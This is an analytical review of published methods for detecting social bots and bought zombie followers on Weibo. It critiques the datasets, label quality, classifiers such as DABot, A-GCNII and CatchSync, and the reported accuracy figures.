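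They then labelled 10,000 bots and 10,000 humans by hand, using six criteria: how complete the profile is, whether the account follows suspiciously many others, how much response its posts get, how many of the posts are original, how regular their timing is and how well they are written. Nearly all of these criteria correspond directly to one or more of the thirty features, which makes the labels easier to predict.

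To expand this set, they used active learning, in which a classifier selects the accounts that a person should label next. If the classifier already gives an account a 99% chance of being a bot, another human opinion probably adds little. It learns more from accounts it cannot place. DABot's version measures uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probability p:

e = −[p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

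This is 1 when p is 0.5 and only 0.29 when p is 0.95. The procedure went as follows:

1. Train a decision tree on the 20,000 labelled accounts.
2. Calculate e for every unlabelled account and pick the 20 with the highest values.
3. Have a person label those 20, add them to the training data and retrain the tree.
4. Repeat until the tree's accuracy has not improved for ten rounds.

This took 171 rounds and 3,420 accounts, fewer than 1% of the unlabelled accounts. The final tree had an accuracy of 98.0%. It then labelled the remaining accounts, and the researchers kept the labels it gave a probability above 75%. After balancing, they had 150,000 bots and 150,000 humans. When they checked a random 1% of these, 99.1% of the labels were correct.

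Active learning saved a lot of work, but the tree supplied at least 276,580 of the 300,000 labels (92%), using the same features on which DABot was then trained and tested. The dataset also excludes accounts that the tree could not clearly classify, which are likely to be hard for any detector.

Wu and colleagues present the larger dataset as an improvement because all nine detection methods had a higher F1 on it than on the original 20,000 accounts. The extra training data probably helped, but each dataset had its own test accounts, and the larger one left out its hardest cases, so part of the increase may come from an easier test. Using the same hand-labelled test accounts for both datasets would have separated the two effects.

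### The network, layer by layer

DABot's classifier is a neural network called RGA, after its three main parts: a residual network, a bidirectional GRU and an attention layer. Its input is the thirty features, rescaled so that their squares add up to 1. The researchers presumably put the features on a common scale first, because the variance of the gaps, if measured in seconds, can run to billions, and the rescaling would then shrink every other feature to almost nothing.

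The residual network has nine convolutional layers. Each slides small sets of weights along the row and calculates weighted sums of neighbouring values. After every three layers, a shortcut adds the values from before those layers back to the result:

h′ = ReLU(h₃ + F)

Here F is the input to the three layers, h₃ is their output, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Shortcuts like this make networks with many layers easier to train.

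The GRU, or gated recurrent unit, then goes through the row one position at a time and keeps a running summary that it updates at each step. One GRU runs from the first feature to the last and another runs backwards, and the network adds their summaries at each position. The attention layer gives every position a weight aᵢ and combines the summaries h′ᵢ into one:

A = Σᵢ aᵢ h′ᵢ

A final layer turns A into a probability between 0 and 1 that the account is a bot.

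Convolutions and GRUs suit data with a natural order, such as words in a sentence. DABot's thirty features, which include name length and follower ratio, have no such order, though Wu and colleagues justify the design by writing that an account's features "can be regarded as a time series". Reordering the features would change which neighbouring ones the convolutions combine. A sequence of posts and the gaps between them would have been a more natural input.

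The results suggest that the elaborate design added little. The test set had 30,000 accounts. If half of them were bots, as in the full dataset, the published percentages correspond to roughly these numbers of errors:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Bots missed (of 15,000) | Humans wrongly flagged (of 15,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.6 | 365 | 453 |
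| Random forest | 98.2 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 266 | 275 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 98.2 | 98.6 | 97.8 | 335 | 216 |
| Convolutional network | 98.7 | 99.1 | 98.3 | 255 | 138 |
| RGA, residual network only | 98.8 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 206 | 151 |
| RGA, complete | 98.9 | 99.3 | 98.4 | 240 | 100 |

Logistic regression, which does little more than add up weighted features, classifies 97.3% of accounts correctly. The complete RGA makes about 480 fewer errors than logistic regression and 200 fewer than the random forest. It makes only 18 fewer than its own residual network alone, and it misses more bots. The attention layer makes a difference of about six accounts out of 30,000. If 0.9% of the labels are wrong, as the spot check suggests, the test set contains about 270 wrong labels, far more than the differences in error counts between the better networks.

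A complicated network had no clear advantage on Twitter data either. In *Research on malicious social robot recognition based on deep learning*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used ten features per account and got 99% accuracy with a random forest and 97% with a small neural network, although the network's F1 was slightly higher.

Wu and colleagues tested which features mattered by removing one group at a time and retraining every classifier. Removing the content features hurt performance the most, and removing the timing features hurt it the least. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since the content group has thirteen features and the timing group has six. The test also used the 20,000 hand-labelled accounts, which averaged only eleven posts each, against 36 in the larger dataset. Eleven posts have ten gaps between them, so the five shortest and five longest gaps are all the gaps. Timing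 may be more useful for accounts with longer histories.

### Bots that had survived Weibo's own filters

An earlier experiment, by a different group, used bots that were probably harder to detect. Wu, Fan and colleagues bought 6,000 Weibo followers from shops on Taobao for *Detecting Marionette Microblog Users for Improved Information Credibility* (2015). Weibo deleted the first 2,000, bought in November 2011, within two days. Of the 4,000 bought the following February, 1,790 lasted five weeks, and about 1,000 were still active after a year. They used these survivors as examples of "marionettes", which include both accounts run by programs and accounts run by hand for pay. For comparison, they used 1,000 accounts whose owners' identities Weibo had verified.

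Their features resembled a shorter version of DABot's: the three profile counts, the posting device, the length of posts, the gaps between them and the share of reposts. They deliberately left out the text of the posts because marionettes with the same operator repost the same messages. A classifier could memorize those messages and then fail on another operator's accounts.

With these features, logistic regression classified 87.5% of the 2,000 accounts correctly, making about 250 errors. The researchers then added information from up to five followers of each account, reasoning that ordinary people seldom follow marionettes. This raised accuracy to 89.5%, or about 40 fewer errors, but required the profiles and posts of 10,000 additional accounts.

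The same algorithm made errors on only 2.7% of DABot's accounts. DABot's additional features and the years between the two studies may explain some of the difference. The choice of bots surely contributed too, because Weibo's filters had already removed the obvious ones from the 2015 sample. Most of the remaining bots followed between 100 and 1,000 accounts, possibly because their operators capped the number to avoid detection.

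The posting device still revealed many of the marionettes. People in the sample posted mostly through Weibo's ordinary website, while marionettes posted mostly through the browser version for phones. The marionette study suggests this is because many real customers can share one mobile IP address, so Weibo cannot block the address without also blocking those customers.

### Which bots get caught

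Features like these work best on bots whose operators have made little effort. A script on a fixed timer has extreme burstiness and low entropy. A repost amplifier has a high share of reposts, very short gaps between posts during a campaign, and few likes on its own posts. A basic zombie follower has an empty profile and a follower ratio near 0.

Operators can change most of these values. Wu and colleagues noticed that bots follow one another, which raises their ratio. If 500 bots each follow 500 customers and nobody follows them back, their ratio is 0. If they also follow each other, each has 499 followers and follows 999 accounts, and the ratio rises to 0.33, which an ordinary person could easily have. Bots can like and comment on each other's posts in the same way.

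Timing is no harder to fake, because a program that copies the gaps between a real person's posts has the same burstiness and entropy as that person. Bots that post rarely are also hard to detect from timing, because they leave too few gaps for any timing measure to be reliable.

Bought accounts are also a problem, because they come with a real person's complete profile, high user level and years of varied posts, and all of DABot's post features are summaries over many posts. If the previous owner wrote 30 of the 40 posts collected and 30% of those were reposts, then ten automatic reposts from the new operator raise the share only to 48%. Adding the account's age, which DABot does not use, would not help either. In *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026), which is not specific to Weibo, bot accounts were on average about two years newer than human accounts, but buying an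 old account removes that difference.

The same features can flag real people. Someone who left their profile blank, has few followers and only reposts news from one phone resembles a bot on most of DABot's measures. The candidate human accounts in DABot's data were active users recommended by Weibo, so its test set probably contained few people like this.

A more recent Weibo classifier may have a worse version of this problem. *Speaking like Humans, Spreading like Machines* (2025) describes a set of boosted decision trees with twelve features, trained and tested on 161 bots and 178 "verified genuine" accounts. Verification status was the most important feature, with a score of 0.401 against 0.151 for the next. If "verified" refers to Weibo's badge, the classifier may mainly have learned to tell badge holders from everyone else. It labeled 24,635 of 38,121 accounts (65%) in discussions of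 the war in Ukraine as bots, and these could include many ordinary people without a badge.

### What an outsider can still collect

Weibo offered researchers a free data interface, but its restrictions were too strict for DABot, so Wu and colleagues collected most of their data with a crawler that downloaded ordinary Weibo pages through several proxy addresses. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues later chose Twitter data partly because most Chinese platforms had refused to open their data interfaces and had taken measures against crawlers.

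Crawling remained possible, however. *Speaking like Humans, Spreading like Machines* collected 289,351 Weibo posts and about 6 million comments dated up to March 2025, along with user attributes, interactions and timestamps. These data cover most of the metadata features, the response to posts and the timing features. The content features need only the posts and the number of pictures attached.

Two of the more useful features, posting device and user level, are less certain to be available. Neither that study nor MisBot lists the posting device among its data. MisBot has a level for each account, but it is the level of paid membership, while DABot's user level reflects how long and how regularly someone has been online. The timing features also require a long run of consecutive posts from each account. A keyword search collects only the posts that mention the keyword, so the gaps between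 them can be much longer than the gaps between the account's consecutive posts.

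## Bots in eleven news events: reposters and original posters need different signals

A researcher who searches Weibo for a news event usually gets only one or two posts from each account, too few for most of DABot's content and timing features. In *Computational propaganda driven by social bots*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2021) at Nanjing University looked for bots in this kind of data. They collected posts by 2.2 million Weibo users about eleven events of 2019 and 2020. The events included a Mercedes that leaked oil in Xi'an, a Tesla that caught fire in Shanghai and a copyright dispute over the picture agency Visual China.

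The classifier had an average AUC of 0.88 across the eleven events, ranging from 0.815 to 0.967. For accounts that mostly repost, the most useful information was the root posts they passed on, while for accounts that mostly write their own posts it was the output of BERT.

### Features for accounts that write nothing

Many reposts on Weibo contain only the stock phrase 转发微博 ("repost"), so a text-based classifier receives the same four characters from bots and people. MisBot's classifiers for posts were about 80% accurate, but they would have little information for telling the two apart if all five posts contained only this phrase.

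Lu and colleagues therefore added three root-post features. The first is the average number of times users reposted the root posts. The second is the number of different root posts divided by the account's total number of reposts. An account that makes ten reposts of only two root posts gets 0.2, while someone who reposts ten different posts gets 1. The third measures how similar the sources of the root posts are.

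The remaining features fall into four groups:

- **Account:** gender, followers, accounts followed and type of verification.
- **Participation:** number of posts about the event, and use of mentions and hashtags.
- **Timing:** average posts per day and average number of posts published at the same time.
- **Text:** variety of words, how often other users' posts repeat the account's, and how closely its wording resembles that of bots.

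BERT measures how closely the wording resembles that of bots. In MisBot, each text became 768 numbers, but here BERT's output is a single feature, which the final classifier can weigh against others such as the account's verification status.

A repost without a remark contains only the phrase 转发微博. The researchers removed this phrase when comparing accounts with each other, because otherwise everyone who reposts without a remark would seem to be copying everyone else. They kept it when comparing posts from the same account, because some bots post nothing else. They also replaced each emoji with its name and each link with the word for "web address", so that these would count as text.

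They then divided the accounts by repost rate and trained separate classifiers on the reposters, the original posters and all accounts together. For each set they used LightGBM and CatBoost, two programs for gradient boosting, a relative of AdaBoost. They merged the six resulting scores first across the sets and then across the two programs.

Lu and colleagues argue that training on both kinds of account together makes the classifier worse, but they give no AUC for a single classifier trained on both. The benefit of separate classifiers might be small, because a decision tree can split on the repost rate first and then use different features on each side of the cut-off, much as separate classifiers would. The differences in feature importance support the claim that the two groups need different information more strongly than the claim that they need different classifiers.

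It is also unclear how the root-post features work for an account that reposts only once. Its share of different root posts is 1 whether or not it is a bot, and its sources cannot vary. If the researchers calculated these two features separately for each account, only the root post's popularity could help classify it.

### Too quiet for a volume threshold

To describe the bots, the researchers had their classifier label all 2,205,025 users. They drew a sample of 144,111, keeping each event's proportion of bots, and fitted a logistic regression. Each coefficient estimates how a feature changes the log-odds that an account is a bot when the other features stay the same. These are the main ones:

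| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Unverified account | 9.15 |
| Similarity to bots' wording | 5.77 |
| Average mentions of other users | −1.76 |
| Share of different root posts | −1.40 |
| Similarity of root-post sources | 1.12 |
| Male | 0.66 |
| Repost rate | −0.56 |
| Variety of words | −0.42 |
| Average posts per day | 0.18 |
| Number of posts | −0.04 |

Almost all the bots were unverified, and they hardly ever mentioned other users. Most claimed to be male, possibly because that was the default at sign-up. The negative coefficient for repost rate compares accounts with the same wording and root-post features, so it does not necessarily mean that bots repost less overall.

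The bots also posted little, averaging 1.17 posts per event against 1.41 for humans. Every account in the data posted at least once, so at most 17% of the bots posted more than once.

Detection rules that look for frequent posting would work poorly on these Weibo bots, which posted less on average than the humans. One study of Twitter during the 2016 US election set the threshold at 50 posts a day on a single topic. That rule would miss practically all of the Weibo bots. Lowering the threshold to two posts would still miss at least 83% of them, and it would probably flag a larger share of the humans than of the bots.

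Lu and colleagues suggest that low activity helps bots avoid Weibo's anti-spam system. An operator with 10,000 accounts need not lose much reach, because using each account once still produces 10,000 reposts. The coefficient for posts per day is positive even though bots posted less in total, perhaps because bots that posted twice tended to do so on the same day.

Writing 10,000 different remarks is harder than repeating a few, at least without a language model. In the discussion of Beijing's 2019 horticultural exhibition, many bots reposted the same root post with emoji or short remarks such as "not bad", "support" and "love it". Any of these could easily come from a real visitor, so a detector has to compare accounts to find the repetition.

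In their review of detection methods, Zhang and colleagues describe this as a general trend in which newer bots look ordinary individually but have clear traits as a group. One Twitter method they cover turns each account's history into a string of letters (T for a comment, C for a repost, G for an original post and A for a like), then searches for long sequences that many accounts share. This works without any text, but an account with only one known action has a one-letter string, which is too short to contain such a sequence.

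An account's own posts can also resemble each other. *Twitter robot detection method based on text perplexity feature and similarity feature* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found unusually high similarity among the past posts of several generations of Twitter bots. Checking this on Weibo would require each account's post history, which a search for one event does not provide.

### A profile partly written by the classifier

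The regression is weaker evidence about real bots than its large coefficients suggest, because the classifier that labelled accounts as bots used much the same features. If the classifier rarely flags verified accounts, almost all the bots in the regression will be unverified, whether or not that is true of real bots.

A coefficient of 9.15 multiplies the odds by e^9.15, or about 9,400, which suggests the classifier flagged almost no verified accounts. The coefficient for wording also reflects the classifier, because the BERT feature is the classifier's own measure of how much an account sounds like a bot. Even the low activity could partly reflect how the classifier uses the number of posts.

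TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) show in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* that even an accurate classifier's errors can change the result of a regression. They used Perspective, a program for detecting toxic comments, which agreed with human labels 92% of the time on their data. In a regression on Perspective's labels, comments with more likes were slightly less likely to be toxic, but this relationship disappeared when they used the human labels. If a classifier's errors are related to the features in the regression, the bias can go in any direction.

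They recommend using a hand-labelled sample to estimate the errors and correct the regression. Only one of the 48 studies they reviewed had made any such correction. Lu and colleagues could at least have run their regression on the accounts whose labels did not come from their classifier and checked whether the coefficients were similar.

### Where an AUC of 0.928 comes from

Lu and colleagues do not say who provided the original labels, but they noticed that some of the bot labels were inaccurate. They cleaned the training labels with Cleanlab, a program that implements the method from *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019).

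The method starts with predictions for each account from a model that did not train on that account. It then calculates a threshold for each class j, the average probability of that class among the nⱼ accounts with that label:

tⱼ = (1/nⱼ) × Σ p(j)

Suppose accounts labelled "bot" have an average bot probability of 0.7. The method uses this average as a threshold, so it treats an account labelled "human" with a bot probability of 0.8 as a likely labelling error. Northcutt and colleagues remove such accounts before training.

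Cleaning the training data is reasonable, because the researchers can still use the validation accounts to test whether it helped. The average AUC was 0.88 when they cleaned only the training data. When they also cleaned the validation labels, it rose to 0.928, with every event above 0.9.

The increase is weak evidence that the classifier is good at finding bots. The cleaning targets accounts whose labels contradict a model's high-confidence predictions, and these accounts lower the AUC most. Suppose a classifier ranks the bot higher in 810 of the 900 pairs formed by 10 bots and 90 humans, for an AUC of 0.90. If five of the humans score higher than all ten bots, removing them eliminates 50 wrongly ranked pairs. The AUC rises to 810/850, or 0.953, although the classifier is the same.

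Some of the removed accounts may have been mislabeled. Others may be people who resemble bots, and a detector needs to be tested on them. Northcutt and colleagues assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on whether the account is truly a bot or a human. That seems unlikely here, since someone who reposts one item without comment is probably harder to label than an obvious advertiser. Rechecking the disputed accounts by hand would have been more convincing. The 0.88 is therefore the better estimate, though it too depends on the original labels.

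Lu and colleagues also do not report training on ten events and testing on the eleventh. That would be especially useful for testing the BERT feature, because a new event brings new slogans.

### Amplifying posts that were already popular

The researchers also used the labels to study whether bots start trends or join them. They took 14,546 root posts that both bots and humans had reposted and found the hour when each group reposted most.

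| Which peak came first | Root posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bots | 2,426 | 17% |
| Same hour | 5,818 | 40% |
| Humans | 6,302 | 43% |

Lu and colleagues call it "guiding" when bots peak first and "amplifying" when humans do. They report that 72.2% of cases were amplifying, excluding posts where both groups peaked in the same hour.

They then measured the strength of each effect. For amplification, they divided the share of bots that reposted at the bots' peak, R_bot, by the corresponding share of humans and by the hours between the peaks:

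amplification = R_bot / ((t_bot − t_human) × R_human)

The formula for guiding is the same, with bots and humans swapped. Amplification was the stronger effect on average, but the balance varied between events. Guiding was more prominent in discussions of an e-sports final and of whether to seal young offenders' records, where the operators may have wanted to change people's minds. Amplification was more prominent in the discussion of Beijing's waste-sorting rules.

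The order of the peaks may be weaker evidence about bots than it seems. Human reposts usually peak soon after an item appears. If only one or two bots repost it, their "peak" is just the hour when they did so, which will often be later. Two randomly chosen humans might also peak after the crowd. Comparing the bots with equally small random groups of humans would show how much of the 72.2% is due to small group size.

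### Linking accounts through what they post

Lu and colleagues compare each account's wording with that of known bots. *Social Bot Identify Method Based on Deep Graph Convolutional Network* (Mao and Xu, 2022) instead links accounts whose posts are similar, so its method can find a group that uses a new slogan. The method also avoids the many requests needed to collect data on who follows whom.

The links between accounts come from single-pass clustering. The program goes through the posts on a topic one at a time and compares each with the existing clusters, using the cosine similarity of their text. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the post joins that cluster. Otherwise it starts a new one. All the accounts in a cluster are then linked to each other.

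Mao and Xu also use thirteen ordinary account features, such as follower count, verification, share of reposts and whether the name is "user" followed by a number. They add three measures of emotional variety. They expect a bot built for a specific task to keep expressing the same emotion, while a person's emotions vary because their posts cover many parts of life. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify posts as positive, angry, sad, afraid, surprised or showing no emotion.

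The first measure counts how many categories appear. The second, Simpson's index, is the chance that two randomly chosen posts belong to different categories:

D = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the share of posts in category i. If all twenty of an account's posts are positive, the index is 0. If ten are positive, four have no emotion, three are angry, two are sad and one is surprised, the index is 0.675. The third measure is the same entropy formula that DABot applies to gaps between posts. All three measures depend on having enough posts; for example, an account with two posts cannot get a Simpson's index above 0.5.

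Using all three raised the AUC only slightly, from 0.9969 to 0.9984. The count of categories on its own made the results worse, and entropy did not improve accuracy.

The classifier is a graph convolutional network (GCN), which combines each account's features with those of the accounts it is linked to. A plain GCN has a problem with clusters like these. When the accounts in a cluster are all linked to each other and to no one else, the first layer replaces each account's features with the cluster average. The accounts then have identical features, so the GCN has to classify all of them as bots or all of them as humans.

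One cluster in the data contained 15 accounts, of which three were bots that had published four identical posts. Classifying all 15 the same way would mean either missing three bots or wrongly flagging 12 people. Mao and Xu used a version called GCNII, which mixes a compressed form of each account's original features, h⁰, back in at every layer:

mix = (1 − α) × neighbours + α × h⁰

They set α to 0.8, so only a fifth of the mix comes from the neighbourhood. They also replaced the equal weights with attention, which gives more weight to accounts with similar features. The weight of account j in the new features of account i is

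pᵢⱼ = e^(β cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)) / Σₖ e^(β cos(hᵢ, hₖ))

where β is a number that the network learns and k runs over account i and its neighbours. Suppose β is 3, the three bots have a cosine of 1 with each other, and each has a cosine of 0.2 with the 12 humans. With equal weights, only 20% of a bot's neighbourhood average would come from bots, including itself. With attention, 73% does. Mao and Xu call the result A-GCNII.

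### Mostly generated bots

Mao and Xu collected accounts that posted under the hashtags "Xinjiang cotton" and "I support Xinjiang cotton" between 17 March and 17 April 2021. After manual labelling and cleaning, they had 6,976. They then added 6,636 artificial bot records from a generator, which brought the total to 13,612, half bots and half humans, so only about 170 of the 6,806 bots were real.

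They don't name the generator. *Research on Expansion Method of Detection Dataset for "Human-like" Socialbots* describes a generative adversarial network for the same purpose. One network produces artificial records, another tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other.

For the main comparison, Mao and Xu trained on 60% of the accounts and tested on the other 40%, about 5,445 accounts. The table's last column converts their accuracies into numbers of errors. The support vector machine is an older method that separates two classes using the boundary with the widest margin between them.

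| Classifier | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89.1 | 82.6 | 99.2 | 90.1 | 592 |
| Random forest | 93.4 | 88.3 | 100.0 | 93.8 | 360 |
| Support vector machine | 95.0 | 91.2 | 99.6 | 95.2 | 273 |
| GCN | 93.6 | 92.3 | 95.2 | 93.8 | 346 |
| GCNII | 97.6 | 95.9 | 99.6 | 97.7 | 129 |
| A-GCNII | 97.8 | 96.3 | 99.5 | 97.9 | 118 |

The model with attention makes only about 11 fewer errors than GCNII. The table omits AUC because the published values do not seem comparable. For the first three classifiers, AUC equals accuracy to four decimal places, as happens on a balanced test set when AUC is calculated from predicted labels instead of scores.

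The balanced data also make the precision look much better than it would be in use. A-GCNII wrongly flags about 3.8% of humans, which would be about 260 people among the 6,976 accounts that Mao and Xu actually collected. Even if it caught all 170 bots among them, its precision would be only about 39%.

Another experiment suggests that the links between similar posts contributed very little to A-GCNII's score. Mao and Xu replaced them with links between accounts that had similar features, regardless of what the accounts had posted about the topic. The AUC was 0.9981 with the account links and 0.9982 with the original links.

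The links made a large difference to the plain GCN's performance, but mainly because of where Mao and Xu placed the artificial accounts in the graph. The AUC was 0.810 when they put all the artificial accounts in one cluster and 0.998 when they gave each its own cluster, although the links between real accounts were the same. The features of an isolated artificial account aren't mixed with those of other accounts, and its lack of neighbours may also reveal that it is artificial, since many real accounts have neighbours.

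The cluster of 15 accounts is more informative about real bots, though it is only one example. Comparing posts grouped three bots that had published the same text with 12 accounts that belonged to people. Many real users will write nearly the same words under a hashtag that is itself a slogan. Text links can narrow the search to a group of accounts, but other features are still needed to separate the bots from the people in it.

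## Zombie followers: bots with almost nothing to read

Every bot in Lu and colleagues' eleven news events had posted at least once, but a zombie follower need not post at all, because the customer pays only for the follow. That leaves a text-based classifier with little or no text to analyze. By 2011, sellers also already knew how to make the account's counts look normal. Two studies of Chinese data from that year examined whom the accounts followed instead of what they wrote.

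### What sellers offered and why people bought

In *'Zombies' and 'phantom' fans haunt online statistics*, Zhang (2011) described two grades of zombie follower on sale for Sina Weibo. The basic zombie had no photo or description, fewer than five posts and at most 10 to 20 followers, though it might follow hundreds of accounts. The "A-level" zombie had a photo, a self-description and topic tags, and could generate 100 to 500 followers of its own. The software behind it could create 2,000 such accounts a day. According to Shine's *Microblog fraudsters adapt to vigilance*, sellers later moved on to "live fans", which post occasionally so that Weibo's administrators will leave them alone.

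Zombies on Tencent Weibo could be very crude. In *Inferring Strange Behavior from Connectivity Pattern in Social Networks*, Jiang, Cui and colleagues found a block of 83,208 accounts that followed, on average, about 24 of the same 30 others. Accounts in the block followed an average of 231 accounts overall and had two followers. Of the study's suspicious accounts, 10,787 had a name made of the letter "a" and a number, such as a27217, and gave 1 January as their birthday.

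Some buyers wanted to look popular, and others hoped that bought followers would attract real ones. According to *Chinese micro-bloggers pay cash for followers* (2011), one seller, Yangcheng Media, asked on its website whether people would rather follow someone with 2,000 followers or 20,000, and answered that "most people have a herd mentality". Buyers could also earn money from advertising. In 2011, an account with more than 2 million followers could reportedly charge 400 to 500 yuan to post or forward an advertisement. Chen reported in *A USD 6,700 ad goes nowhere* that Weibo later suspended an account with 3.8 million followers for "data fraud" after a dispute over an advertisement.

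Basic zombie followers fell in price from at least 4 yuan per thousand in 2011 to 1 yuan per thousand in 2019. Caixin's *Why Faking Engagement on Short-Video Apps Is Pricey* (2019) put "near-real" followers for video apps at about 400 yuan per thousand. Those apps rank accounts partly by views and likes, so fake followers have to watch and like videos too. On Weibo the follower count mattered most, and sellers could raise it with accounts that imitated almost no real user behaviour.

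### Why text and counts fail

An account without posts gives a text-based classifier an empty input. An encoder such as BERT turns every empty input into the same vector, so a classifier that uses only posts gives a zombie and a silent human the same score. MisBot avoided the problem by excluding inactive accounts. DABot would also be less accurate on these accounts, because 24 of its 30 features are calculated from posts.

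Copied posts don't help a classifier much, because a joke that a live fan copies from a person is still human writing. Comparing wording across accounts, which helped detect reposters, works only if the seller gives several accounts the same text.

Simple counts catch the basic grade of zombie. With 15 followers and 300 accounts followed, it has a DABot follower ratio of 15 / 315, or about 0.05. But an A-level zombie with 300 followers and 300 accounts followed has an ordinary ratio of 0.5. Its photo and description complete its profile, and a few posts are enough to pass a check on post count.

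### CatchSync: following the same unusual kind of account

A zombie has to follow its customers, however well disguised it is. *Detecting Suspicious Following Behavior in Multimillion-Node Social Networks* (Jiang, Cui and colleagues, 2014) proposes looking for this behaviour instead of for posts and links, which a zombie may not have. The method, CatchSync, needs no labelled accounts for training. The paper *CatchSync* (Jiang, Cui and colleagues) describes it in full and tests it on Twitter and on a Tencent Weibo network of 117 million accounts and 3.1 billion follows.

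CatchSync describes each followed account by its follower count and its authoritativeness, which is higher when the account's followers also follow other authoritative accounts. A customer who has bought 50,000 zombies has many followers but little authoritativeness, because zombies mostly follow other customers. Jiang, Cui and colleagues add in *Catching Synchronized Behaviors in Large Networks* that customers often end up with similar follower counts, above those of ordinary users and below those of real celebrities.

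The method puts all accounts on a grid by these two numbers, with lines at powers of two. Customers tend to land in the same few cells, where hardly anyone else is. For a given follower, let f_g be the share of the accounts it follows that lie in cell g, and b_g the share of all accounts in that cell. The two measures are then

synchronicity = Σ f_g²

normality = Σ f_g b_g

An account's synchronicity is the chance that two random picks from the accounts it follows are in the same cell, where both picks can be the same account. This equals one minus the Simpson's index that Mao and Xu used for emotions. An account's normality is the chance that a random pick from the accounts it follows is in the same cell as a random account from the whole network.

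High synchronicity alone is not suspicious. Someone who follows only school friends, all with a few dozen followers, may have every one of them in the same cell, but that cell is very common. Jiang and colleagues therefore worked out the lowest synchronicity s_min that an account with normality n can have:

s_min = (−Mn² + 2n − s_b) / (1 − M s_b)

Here M is the number of cells and s_b is the synchronicity of the whole network, Σ b_g². CatchSync measures how far each account's synchronicity exceeds this minimum and flags the account if that excess is more than three standard deviations above the average.

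In a made-up network with M = 100 and s_b = 0.12, suppose the cell with the customers holds 0.1% of all accounts and the most common cell holds 30%. Three accounts each follow 20 others:

| Follower | Synchronicity | Normality | Minimum | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zombie: 18 customers, 2 accounts in the common cell | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Reader of many kinds of account | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
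| Person who follows only friends, all in the common cell | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.23 |

The second reader follows 8 accounts in the common cell, 6 in a cell that holds 10% of the network, 4 in a cell that holds 5%, and 2 celebrities in a cell that holds 0.1%. The person who follows only friends has the highest synchronicity, but the zombie has by far the largest excess.

A seller can disguise the zombie by having it follow other people too. If it follows 10 customers and 10 accounts in the common cell, its excess drops to 0.31, not far above that of the person with only friends. Jiang and colleagues tested this kind of disguise by adding 31,000 fake followers to an artificial network of 3 million accounts. Their method's accuracy was 0.956 without disguise, 0.764 when half of each fake's follows went to random accounts, and 0.792 when half went to popular ones. Three competing methods reached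 at most 0.525 with either disguise.

### A weak result on real accounts

For the test on Tencent Weibo, the researchers sampled 1,000 accounts, half of them from those CatchSync had flagged. Five students checked each account's page for signs such as a patterned name, hundreds of follows without a single post, or repeated advertisements. The researchers labeled an account suspicious if at least three students judged it so, and only 237 accounts met that threshold.

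CatchSync had an accuracy of 0.694, and SPOT, a classifier that uses words and malicious links, had 0.653. Flagging every account that either method flagged raised accuracy to 0.785. But labelling all 1,000 accounts normal would have given an accuracy of 0.763, higher than either method alone. The combination classified only 22 more accounts correctly than that. The study's headline improvement of 20% on Tencent Weibo is the combination's gain over SPOT alone.

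Since 500 of the accounts came from the flagged set, at least 263 flagged accounts had a "normal" label. On Twitter, with 173 suspicious accounts, the number was at least 327, which would limit accuracy to 0.673. The study reports 0.751, so the researchers presumably used a different cut-off for the accuracy figures than for the sample.

CatchSync's measured errors may be due as much to the labels as to the method. The students judged pages one at a time, and a convincing zombie's page looks ordinary. If CatchSync correctly identified a zombie by its follows but the students saw nothing wrong with its page, the detection was counted as an error.

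CatchSync did much better on the 10,787 accounts with script-like names and 1 January birthdays, finding 96.7% of them. But these were among the crudest zombies on the site, and recall does not measure how many real people the method also flagged. CatchSync also needs enough follows to compare, and *The Art of Social Bots* (2019), a review, points out that it cannot score bots with very few links. The review suggests combining it with methods that use content.

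### Customers with the same followers

In *Discover Millions of Spammers in Weibo*, Zhang and Lu started with the customers who buy zombie followers. If a seller owns 100,000 zombies and sells them all to two customers with few real followers, both end up with nearly the same follower list. Zhang and Lu published the study in 2016 as *Discover millions of fake followers in Weibo*, but the data are from November 2011.

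They measured overlap with the Jaccard similarity, the number of followers two accounts share divided by the number who follow at least one of them:

J = shared / (followers of A + followers of B − shared)

If account A has 100,000 followers, account B has 102,000 and they share 96,000, their Jaccard similarity J (shared followers divided by distinct followers across both accounts) is 96,000 / 106,000, or 0.91. Two accounts with 100,000 followers each, chosen at random from 200 million users, would share about 50, for a J of 0.00025.

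Nobody outside Weibo had the complete follower lists, so Zhang and Lu estimated the overlaps from a sample:

1. They tried random account numbers up to 10 billion and found 1.08 million that belonged to real accounts, about 0.5% of the site.
2. They downloaded the list of everyone those accounts followed. This was feasible because Weibo let almost nobody follow more than 2,000 accounts.
3. They compared the sampled followers of every pair among the 10,000 most-followed accounts, all of which had at least 50,000 followers.
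4. They called accounts near-duplicates if their J was above 0.9, and suspected every account that followed at least two near-duplicates.

Random sampling reduces the shared and total follower counts by the same proportion, so J stays about the same. Even the smallest accounts in the comparison had about 250 followers in the sample, enough for a usable estimate.

The search produced 395 near-duplicates and an estimated 11.90 million fake followers, 4.56% of all Weibo accounts. The fake accounts made 741 million follows, 9.5% of the total. Zhang and Lu sorted them into 34 groups, which they took to come from different producers. The table shows four of these groups, with DABot's ratio calculated from each group's average counts.

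| Group | Fake followers | Near-duplicates | Average followers | Average accounts followed | Follower ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love Shopping | 310,000 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Telecom Animation | 650,000 | 5 | 11 | 36 | 0.23 |
| Sydney Coupon | 190,000 | 117 | 93 | 925 | 0.09 |
| Chinese medicine | 80,000 | 10 | 251 | 505 | 0.33 |

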